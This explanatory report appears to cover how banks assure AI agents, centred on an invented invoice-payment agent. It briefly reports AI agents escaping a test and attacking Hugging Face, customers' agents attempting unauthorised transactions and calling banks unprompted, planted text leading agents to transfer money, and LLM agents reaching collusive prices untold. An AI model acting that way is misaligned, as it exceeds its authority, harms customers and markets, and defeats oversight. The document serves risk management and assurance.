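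The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, led several large and mid-sized US banks to examine their own agents. Reuters, citing anonymous people in banking and the wider industry, reported on 23 November 2026 that no bank had been affected by such incidents. That statement covers only agents that escape their restrictions, so it doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

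According to the same sources, banks are limiting how long their agents can run and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. They are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, and testing how to keep processing loans and checking for fraud if they have to shut an agent down. One source said the attack had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. These precautions could prevent losses, but they also mean that a clean record in 2026 would be evidence about tightly restricted agents.

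Customers' agents have caused more visible trouble. In late October 2026, Axios reported that US banks had found traces of AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Many had apparently logged in with passwords customers gave them, while others seemed to have entered without permission, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). Fong's opinion column *Rogue AI agents in bank accounts spark Wall Street security crackdown* names JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley, and says some agents telephoned the banks' call centres without being asked to and attempted unauthorised transactions.

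Neither account includes a figure for money lost. The control that failed was the shared password. Banks responded by limiting some automated logins to read-only access, and some also changed their terms. The Blaze reports that under the current terms at Wells Fargo and Citi, customers who let an agent into their accounts accept responsibility for its mistakes. Whether such terms are enforceable depends partly on the rules on unauthorised payments, which a contract can't always override.

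### What surveys of incidents count

Surveys suggest that incidents are much more common than the few public cases indicate. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of financial services, 20% of respondents reported AI-related security incidents and 21% were unsure whether any had occurred. Nearly a third of participants skipped the question, so if the percentages cover only those who answered, 20% is about 45 people.

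But this question was about AI in general. An employee pasting customer records into a chatbot would count, while an agent paying the wrong supplier might not, because nobody has breached the bank's security. The answers therefore can't show how often agents take harmful actions.

A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) did ask about agents, and 65% of respondents reported an incident in the past year. The survey covered all industries. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned it. According to the published summary, 35% reported financial losses, but it is unclear whether this means 35% of all respondents or 35% of those who had an incident (about 23% of all respondents). The summary also gives no amounts, so the losses could include anything from a few hours of lost work to a stolen payment.

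### Trials with real customers

The FCA's AI Live Testing could provide better evidence. The first firms joined the voluntary scheme in October 2025, according to Towers (2026), who runs the FCA's advanced analytics unit. They included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and focused on retail services such as helping customers resolve debts (Financial Reporter, *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*).

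Eight more firms began testing in April 2026, among them Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and the payment company GoCardless. Their projects include payments by agents, money-laundering checks and support for investors. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that the trials take place under controlled conditions but with real customers.

No results are available yet. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, after the second group has finished. It also promised a separate report, due later in 2026, on good and poor practice in the use of AI (FCA, 2026). The evaluation would be most useful if it included how many actions each agent took, how many of them staff had to reverse, and how the same system performed in tests beforehand. Even with those figures, the results might be better than an ordinary firm would get, because the participating firms volunteered and had help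 from the regulator and a specialist testing company.

No published study appears to compare a financial agent's test results with its results in production. Naresh Raheja, a risk consultant and former OCC official, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. His informed opinion fits the reasons for doubting benchmarks, but it does not show how large the difference is.

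A bank could measure the difference between test and live error rates, but it would take a long time. Suppose the invented bank's agent got one invoice in 1,000 wrong in tests, and clerks then checked 90 of its smaller live payments a day, a 5% sample. After 50 working days they would have checked 4,500 payments and, at the same error rate, would expect to find four or five errors. Finding eight could mean that the agent does worse in real use, but it could easily be chance.

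### Why the public list is short

No common rule requires financial firms to report harmful actions by agents, and existing duties to report technology incidents may not cover them. If a customer complains, the bank can refund her and settle confidentially. It may also record the loss as a processing error without mentioning the agent.

Crypto losses are easier to see than bank losses. Anyone can inspect a transfer on a public blockchain, and both Lobstar Wilde and the agents in the May attack operated on a public social network. A bank's payments appear only in its own records and its customers' statements. The best-known losses come from crypto, but this does not show that crypto agents make more mistakes than banks' agents. Crypto agents probably operate with fewer limits, however.

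Large losses are also more likely to become public than small ones. A listed bank would find it very hard to conceal a loss as large as Knight Capital's 460 million dollars, so the absence of reports is reasonable evidence that no bank's agent has yet caused a loss on that scale. Losses of 840 dollars could happen every day at several banks without reaching a newspaper, so the absence of reports is almost no evidence about them.

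The absence of a large loss does not show that agents would be safe with more authority. Most firms in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey still had people making the decisions or actively overseeing the agent. A good record under those conditions reflects human oversight and limits on the agent's authority as well as the model, and it may not last if a bank removes the oversight or the limits.

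The crypto cases show that both kinds of failure happen outside the laboratory. In one, an agent sent far more than it should have, with no sign of an attack, and in the other, an attacker used planted text to make agents transfer money. Two cases are enough to justify a limit on transfers, which is easy to build, but too few to estimate how often a bank would need it.

Researchers can't estimate how often agents fail without knowing how many actions the agents have taken. One bad payment would be an excellent record over a million payments but not over a thousand. None of the surveys collects this number, and firms rarely publish it.

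Visa's "hundreds" of purchases is one of the few counts available, but a sample that small is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose Visa's agents made 500 purchases and every one went well. If each purchase had an independent chance p of going wrong, the chance of all 500 succeeding would be (1 − p)^500, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.6%. A perfect record over 500 payments is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 0.6%, which would produce 3,000 wrong payments a year at the invented bank.

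## How a firm assures the whole system

The invented bank can't determine from published tests and the public record whether its invoice agent is safe enough. It has to gather evidence about its own system and decide what that evidence justifies. People often use four words for this work interchangeably.

Evaluation measures how the agent performs. The bank might run it on 1,000 old invoices and find that it pays 998 correctly. Validation checks whether the system is fit for a particular purpose, such as whether 998 in 1,000 is good enough for an agent that pays up to 10,000 dollars without approval. An audit checks whether stated controls operate. An auditor could pick 50 payments above 10,000 dollars and look for the approval behind each one. Assurance is the bank's justified confidence, based on all this work and open to independent challenge, that the system stays within acceptable risk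 in this use.

A system can pass one of these checks and fail another. The auditor may find all 50 approvals even though the approver read none of the invoices. The agent may score 99.8% and still fail validation because the old invoices were all in English and a third of the bank's suppliers now write in Spanish.

| | Model-level evaluation | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A model, or a model in a standard test setting | The model with the bank's own tools, permissions, data, software checks and staff |
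| Evidence | Scores on a fixed set of cases | Scores, tests of controls, drills, live results, audit findings and suppliers' documents |
| Independence | Often the developer, or researchers with no connection to the bank | People who did not build the agent and have the standing to stop it |
| Duration | Describes one version on one date | Lasts as long as the agent runs, with new evidence after each change |
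| Who decides | Researchers decide what counts as a correct answer | A named manager decides whether the bank accepts the risk |

The bank has to choose how many wrong payments are acceptable, because no test can determine that number. It should preferably choose before it sees the results, since a manager who has already seen a score of 99.7% may convince herself that 99.7% is enough. In its June draft, the FSB also prefers firms to set performance thresholds in advance where they can.

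### What carries over from model risk management

The April guidance on model risk excludes agents, but a bank can still borrow from it. The most useful part is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes as critical analysis by objective experts. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to bring about changes. The team that built the invoice agent has spent months fixing the failures it knew about, so other people are more likely to find the rest. The FSB's draft similarly has firms assign monitoring to staff who did not design the system.

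The guidance also separates validation from internal audit. Auditors check whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the validators' tests. In urgent cases, the guidance allows a bank to use a model before finishing validation, provided the bank considers controls such as limits on the model's use. A bank can likewise limit an agent to small payments at first.

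Other parts, such as outcomes analysis, fit agents badly. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with later events, but when an agent pays the wrong supplier, weeks may pass before any event reveals the mistake. The FSB adds that a firm must judge whether the agent's steps were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal, and calls this an active area of research.

Validation before first use is also less informative for an agent, because its steps vary and small changes to the wording of its instructions can significantly change what it does. The bank therefore has to run each test invoice several times, varying the wording of the instructions somewhat. According to Steptoe, one-time validation may be insufficient under the OCC's framework for systems whose outputs vary or whose behaviour changes through updates, prompts or third parties' modifications.

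A firm may also be unable to fix a deteriorating model in the usual ways. The Federal Reserve's guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it, but the hypothetical bank can't recalibrate a language model that belongs to another company. It can still change the agent's instructions, tools and limits.

Validators also assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design makes sense. For a language model, nobody at the bank can examine the training data or follow the calculation from invoice to payment. The technology blogger quintona, in *Agent Risk Management*, suggests asking instead whether the agent's objective, tools, permissions and human checkpoints make sense for the work. This is one practitioner's opinion, written with a language model's help, but a bank can act on it, for example by asking why an invoice agent needs to read the whole mailbox.

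### A short assurance case for the invoice agent

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to supporting evidence and states its assumptions. Engineers have long written such arguments, usually called safety cases, for dangerous installations. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

The invented bank's main claim might be that its invoice agent, under its present limits, will stay within the bank's accepted risk for the next six months. Under the finance director's definition of that risk, fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices may end in a wrong payment, no money may go to an account that an employee has not confirmed, and a fault that affects many invoices must stop within ten minutes.

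The first threshold allows far fewer errors than the agent makes on its own. If the agent gets one invoice in 1,000 wrong, the software checks and the approvers have to stop more than nine in ten of its mistakes to meet that threshold. The claim could therefore be true of the whole system even though it is false of the agent alone.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 genuine invoices ends in a wrong payment | Clerks checked 30,000 consecutive invoices and found no wrong payment | Future invoices resemble these, and the clerks would have noticed a wrong payment |
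| No money goes to an unconfirmed account | The payment tool refused every test payment to an account off the approved list, and the bank knows who can edit the list | Employees confirm accounts by telephone, and the agent has no other way to pay |
| A fault that affects many invoices stops within ten minutes | In timed drills on a copy of the system, engineers introduced faults and the circuit breaker suspended the agent | A real fault would change something that the circuit breaker measures |
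| These results still describe the system in use | The bank records each version of the model, instructions and tools, and repeats its tests after a change | The supplier announces changes to the model |

The sub-claims cover honest invoices, forged invoices, faults that spread and changes over time. But an agent could forward the mailbox to a stranger without violating any of them, so the bank would need a separate claim about confidential data.

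Suppose an internal auditor asks how the clerks checked the 30,000 invoices. They compared each payment with the purchase order the agent had selected. The agent selected the wrong company's order for the 840-dollar invoice from the cash-machine company with the similar name. The payment matched that order, so a clerk marked it as correct. The auditor asks suppliers for account statements and finds four invoices that the agent paid to the wrong company.

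This defeats the first sub-claim, so the main claim fails too. Nobody falsified anything and the clerks followed their instructions, but the assumption that they would notice a wrong payment was false for one kind of mistake. The bank could add tax number matching to the payment tool, teach clerks to find the order themselves, and run the trial again. Until then, it should reduce the agent's limits.

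### How many clean invoices are enough

The trial needs 30,000 invoices because of a statistical rule. If each invoice has the same independent chance p of ending in a wrong payment, the chance of no failures in n invoices is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the bank sees no failures in n invoices, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At a higher rate, it would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

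To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 invoices, the bank needs 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 clean invoices. The agent handles that many in 15 working days. But an invoice counts as clean only if somebody has checked it, and at five minutes each, 30,000 checks take 2,500 hours.

If one invoice fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the bank would need to extend the trial to around 47,000 invoices, or 24 days. Good systems also often fail this trial. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the claim allows, the chance of 30,000 clean invoices is only about 22%. For a good chance of passing at the first attempt, the system's failure rate must be many times lower than the bank claims.

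The bank should count every invoice since the system last changed, including those that came before a failure. If it instead restarts the count after each failure, it may eventually get 15 clean days by chance. At a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, each 15-day period has a 5% chance of being clean. A year contains 16 full periods, so the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%.

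The calculation also assumes that the invoices are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose 600 suppliers each send 50 invoices in a fixed layout, and the agent reads a given layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The 30,000 invoices then amount to only 600 independent trials. If the agent reads all 600 layouts correctly, the bank can be confident that it would misread fewer than 0.5% of similar layouts (3/600). The bank knows that the agent can read these suppliers' invoices, but has much weaker evidence that it can read a new supplier's.

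Invoices from the same supplier are usually partly related. Statisticians often make an approximate adjustment for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. With 50 invoices per supplier and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The 30,000 invoices then count as about 2,800 independent ones, which would support a claim of roughly 1 in 900.

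Unnoticed failures have a similar effect. If clerks would notice 80% of wrong payments, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and the bank needs 37,500 clean invoices. It can estimate the 80% by planting faulty invoices, but only for the kinds of fault it thinks to plant. The clerks' method couldn't detect the mistake that the auditor found, however many invoices the trial included. Complaints may also arrive after the trial ends, for example if it lasts 15 days and suppliers wait 30 days before they chase a payment.

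A clean trial provides almost no evidence about rare attacks. If one invoice in 100,000 contains a planted instruction, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 30,000 contains none. The bank could plant its own attacks, but the rule still wouldn't apply, because thieves don't choose their attacks at random. The fact that the payment tool blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts is better evidence of protection against attacks than any number of days without one.

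Finally, a model update breaks the count, because the 30,000 invoices then describe an agent that the bank no longer uses.

### Gathering the evidence in stages

A bank can't observe how an agent handles real payments without letting it make some, so it has to give the agent authority before it has all the evidence. It can limit the possible loss by giving that authority in steps.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the bank learns | What remains unknown |
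|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Process old invoices in a copy of the systems | How its decisions compare with known results | How live tools, suppliers and new frauds behave |
| Running beside staff | Read live invoices and request payments that nobody executes | Where it disagrees with clerks on current work | What happens after a payment |
| Small limits | Pay up to 500 dollars to 50 long-standing suppliers | Whether payments arrive and who complains | How it handles larger or stranger invoices |
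| Wider limits | Pay up to 10,000 dollars to all approved suppliers | Results across its normal work | Rare failures |
| Monitoring | Continue under the same limits | Whether results are getting worse | Failures that no check detects |
| Retesting after a change | Return to an earlier stage | Whether the old results still hold | Effects that appear only in use |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | Whether staff can manage without it | |

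Replay is fast and cheap, but it needs careful preparation. The bank has to restore the ledger to its state before each payment, or the ledger will show the agent that the invoice is already paid. The old decisions may also be wrong, so when the agent's decision differs from a clerk's, somebody has to find out which was right.

The best time to collect 30,000 checked invoices is while the agent runs beside staff. Clerks are still processing every invoice then, so the bank doesn't have to pay for 2,500 hours of extra checking. Software can compare each payment the agent requests with the clerk's own, and another person reviews only the differences. The clerk must find the purchase order herself and decide before seeing the agent's request. This method can't detect mistakes that the clerk and the agent both make, and it becomes much more expensive once the bank has reassigned the clerks.

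A clean record at one stage is only partial evidence that the agent is ready for the next. Small invoices from familiar suppliers are the easiest work, so 30,000 successes at 500 dollars may show little about how the agent would handle a 9,000-dollar invoice from a new company. The bank should therefore write down in advance which results would justify raising the limit and which would justify lowering it again.

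Some systems should never get past the early stages. In one case in the FSB's draft, a large international bank tested a new machine-learning model for its trading business. The model did not consistently outperform the simpler one already in use, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in production. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The draft also describes a firm that barred its new agent from all financial transactions until the firm had done more tests, including some in which reviewers tried to persuade the agent to exceed its limits.

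After a change to the agent, the bank can again replay the 30,000 saved invoices, running them through the new version overnight, then have it work beside staff for a few days before restoring its limits. Replay alone may be enough for a corrected spelling in the instructions, but a new model or payment tool needs more testing. Mayer Brown advises banks to put any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy through formal change control.

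The bank also needs to set conditions for withdrawing the agent, because people will depend on it by the time withdrawal comes up. If the bank decides in advance to suspend the agent after three wrong payments in a week, nobody has to argue for suspension while 2,000 invoices are waiting.

### When the model belongs to somebody else

The bank can inspect its own instructions, permissions, logs and software checks, but it usually can't see the code, data or methods behind a supplier's model. The Federal Reserve's guidance acknowledges this problem for conventional vendor models, but still treats validating them as important. Similarly, under Singapore's rules for agents and other AI, firms remain accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026).

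The FSB's draft describes some international banks that ask suppliers for standard disclosures, often called AI cards. If a card is incomplete, the banks may seek an outside attestation, run extra tests or require an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses. Extra tests may show how the model behaves, but an indemnity gives the bank no information about how likely a loss is.

The fourth sub-claim in the invoice agent's assurance case depends on notice of changes. The FSB warns that suppliers may change the underlying model without adequate notice. The bank should therefore negotiate a right to notice and to keep using a fixed version while it tests the new one. It can also run the same 200 invoices through the agent every morning to look for unannounced changes. This would reveal a large change but probably not a small one. If the agent's error rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 3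 in 1,000, the average number of errors in the morning test would rise only from 0.2 to 0.6.

The bank also needs a way to change model providers. Another company's model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank would have to gather much of its assurance evidence again. If it occasionally runs past invoices through a second model, it will know roughly how ready it is to switch. Its fallback is to pay invoices by hand.

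On 11 September 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and National Credit Union Administration proposed to replace the 2023 US guidance on suppliers. They later moved the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until they adopt a final version.

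Under the proposal, a bank would assess each supplier's risks, oversee the supplier in proportion to those risks, decide which remaining risks to accept and set up suitable governance. Examiners would consider the bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that banks would still be liable for regulated activities that suppliers carry out on their behalf.

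According to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal reserves heightened oversight for relationships in which there is a material likelihood that an abnormal event, such as an attack or a disruption, would cause serious harm. A routine model update may not count as an abnormal event, even though it could change how the agent handles every invoice. A bank that reads the test narrowly might monitor the supplier for server failures but overlook model updates.

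Subcontractors present a similar difficulty. The invented bank might buy its agent from a software company that uses an AI developer's model. Under the proposal, the developer's involvement would not by itself create a presumption that the bank should oversee it directly. The bank would rely on the software company to manage the developer, so it would need the company to pass on notice of model changes. The agencies also say there are no generally expected contract terms. This leaves the bank free to negotiate, but it also means the bank can't tell a reluctant supplier that its regulator expects a notice clause.

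A small bank has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer or to test its models thoroughly. In November 2026, three banking and fintech associations founded the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council (T-PASC) to share this work. A supplier would undergo one common assessment that many banks could use, and repeat it after a material change in its business or operations, according to National Law Review's *T-PASC Launches to Develop Common Standards for Bank Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The FDIC and state supervisors support the council and will take part as observers, but they stress that an assessment does not replace a bank's own responsibility, according to National Law Review's *FDIC and State Banking Regulators Announce Support for T-PASC Initiative* (2026).

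Shared assessments could work well for questions that have the same answer at every bank, such as how the supplier protects data. They can't establish whether a particular bank gave its agent too much access. If the assessors overlook a weakness, every bank that relies on them may overlook it too.

### What one firm's assurance cannot cover

An assurance case covers one firm's system, but some harms arise only when many firms act at once. Suppose 40 brokers use trading agents built on the same model. After bad news, each agent tries to sell $20 million of the same bond. Every sale is within its firm's limits, and each firm's tests showed that the market could absorb a sale of that size. Together the agents offer $800 million of the bond within minutes, and the price collapses.

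The FSB warns that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure could produce correlated behaviour and worsen market stress. Such behaviour can arise from herding, where traders copy each other and disregard their own information, or from a common reaction, where they independently interpret the same news in the same way.

The experimental evidence on herding is fairly reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, had language models take part in a trading experiment that other researchers had run with people. The models relied more on their own information than the people had, and followed the crowd less. However, they could be led to herd when instructed to maximise profit, which is close to how a real trading agent would be instructed.

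That experiment gave the traders different private information, so it did not test what happens when identical models read identical news. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different models make overlapping mistakes, which is more relevant to whether models would react alike. This overlap suggests that using models from different companies would reduce common reactions but not eliminate them. But nobody can derive the size of a market fall from answers to test questions.

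Agents can also raise prices above competitive levels without any agreement between firms. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had LLM agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

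Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar among simulated traders that learned by trial and error. The traders did not communicate, but they learned to hold back from competing, which raised their profits. This happened partly because they shared a bias in how they learned. These traders were not language models, and both experiments used markets far simpler than real ones. The experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be.

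A firm that tests its agent alone would miss whether agents tend to sell together or keep prices high. It could test for this in a simulated market, running the agent against copies of itself and agents built on other models, but it would have to guess which agents its competitors use and how much they hold. Supervisors are better placed to find out because they can ask every firm which models it uses and for what. The FSB also suggests joint scenario tests and sector exercises with AI suppliers. A stock exchange can halt the market after a sharp fall, regardless of which agents caused it.

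A bank can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its invoice agent, its dispute agent and the monitor that watches both use one model, a bad update could affect all three at once. The Federal Reserve's guidance on conventional models calls for banks to consider such shared dependencies when they assess their overall risk, and this part of the guidance applies well to agents.

### The risk of paperwork

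Assurance cases can become documents that people write to get approval. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed dangers that a careful one would have found. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, so preparing the case became a paperwork exercise.

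Banks could easily repeat this mistake. People may make the same assumption about an agent that has paid 300,000 invoices without visible trouble, and the team writing the case usually wants the agent approved. Supervisory guidance can unintentionally contribute to the mistake. According to the National Law Review, the US agencies believe that people used their 2023 guidance on suppliers as a checklist, although the agencies had said it was not prescriptive. As a result, supplier relationships received extra scrutiny regardless of their risk.

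The Nimrod accident shows that a bad assurance case can be worse than none, because it gives people unjustified confidence. The accident is weaker evidence against assurance cases in general. The review found that a proper one could have identified the danger, and the aircraft's long record of safe flights would have misled people even without an assurance case. Little research compares systems that have assurance cases with similar systems that don't, so the evidence that they help comes mainly from argument and from experience in other industries.

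A bank can make empty paperwork less likely by writing claims that could turn out to be false. Wrong payments could disprove "fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices ends in a wrong payment", but not "the agent is subject to robust oversight". The case should also state which results would lead to lower limits for the agent, and the challenger should have the power to lower them. If no challenge has changed anything after a year, either the system is exceptionally good or the challenges are too weak. To help find out which, the bank could plant a flaw in the case, such as an outdated test result, and see whether the challenger catches it.

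Writing fewer assurance cases also helps. A bank that doesn't write one for its email-drafting tool has more time to challenge the one for its invoice agent. Singapore's new guidelines accept basic policies, such as restrictions on entering client information, for uses where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm, according to The Straits Times.
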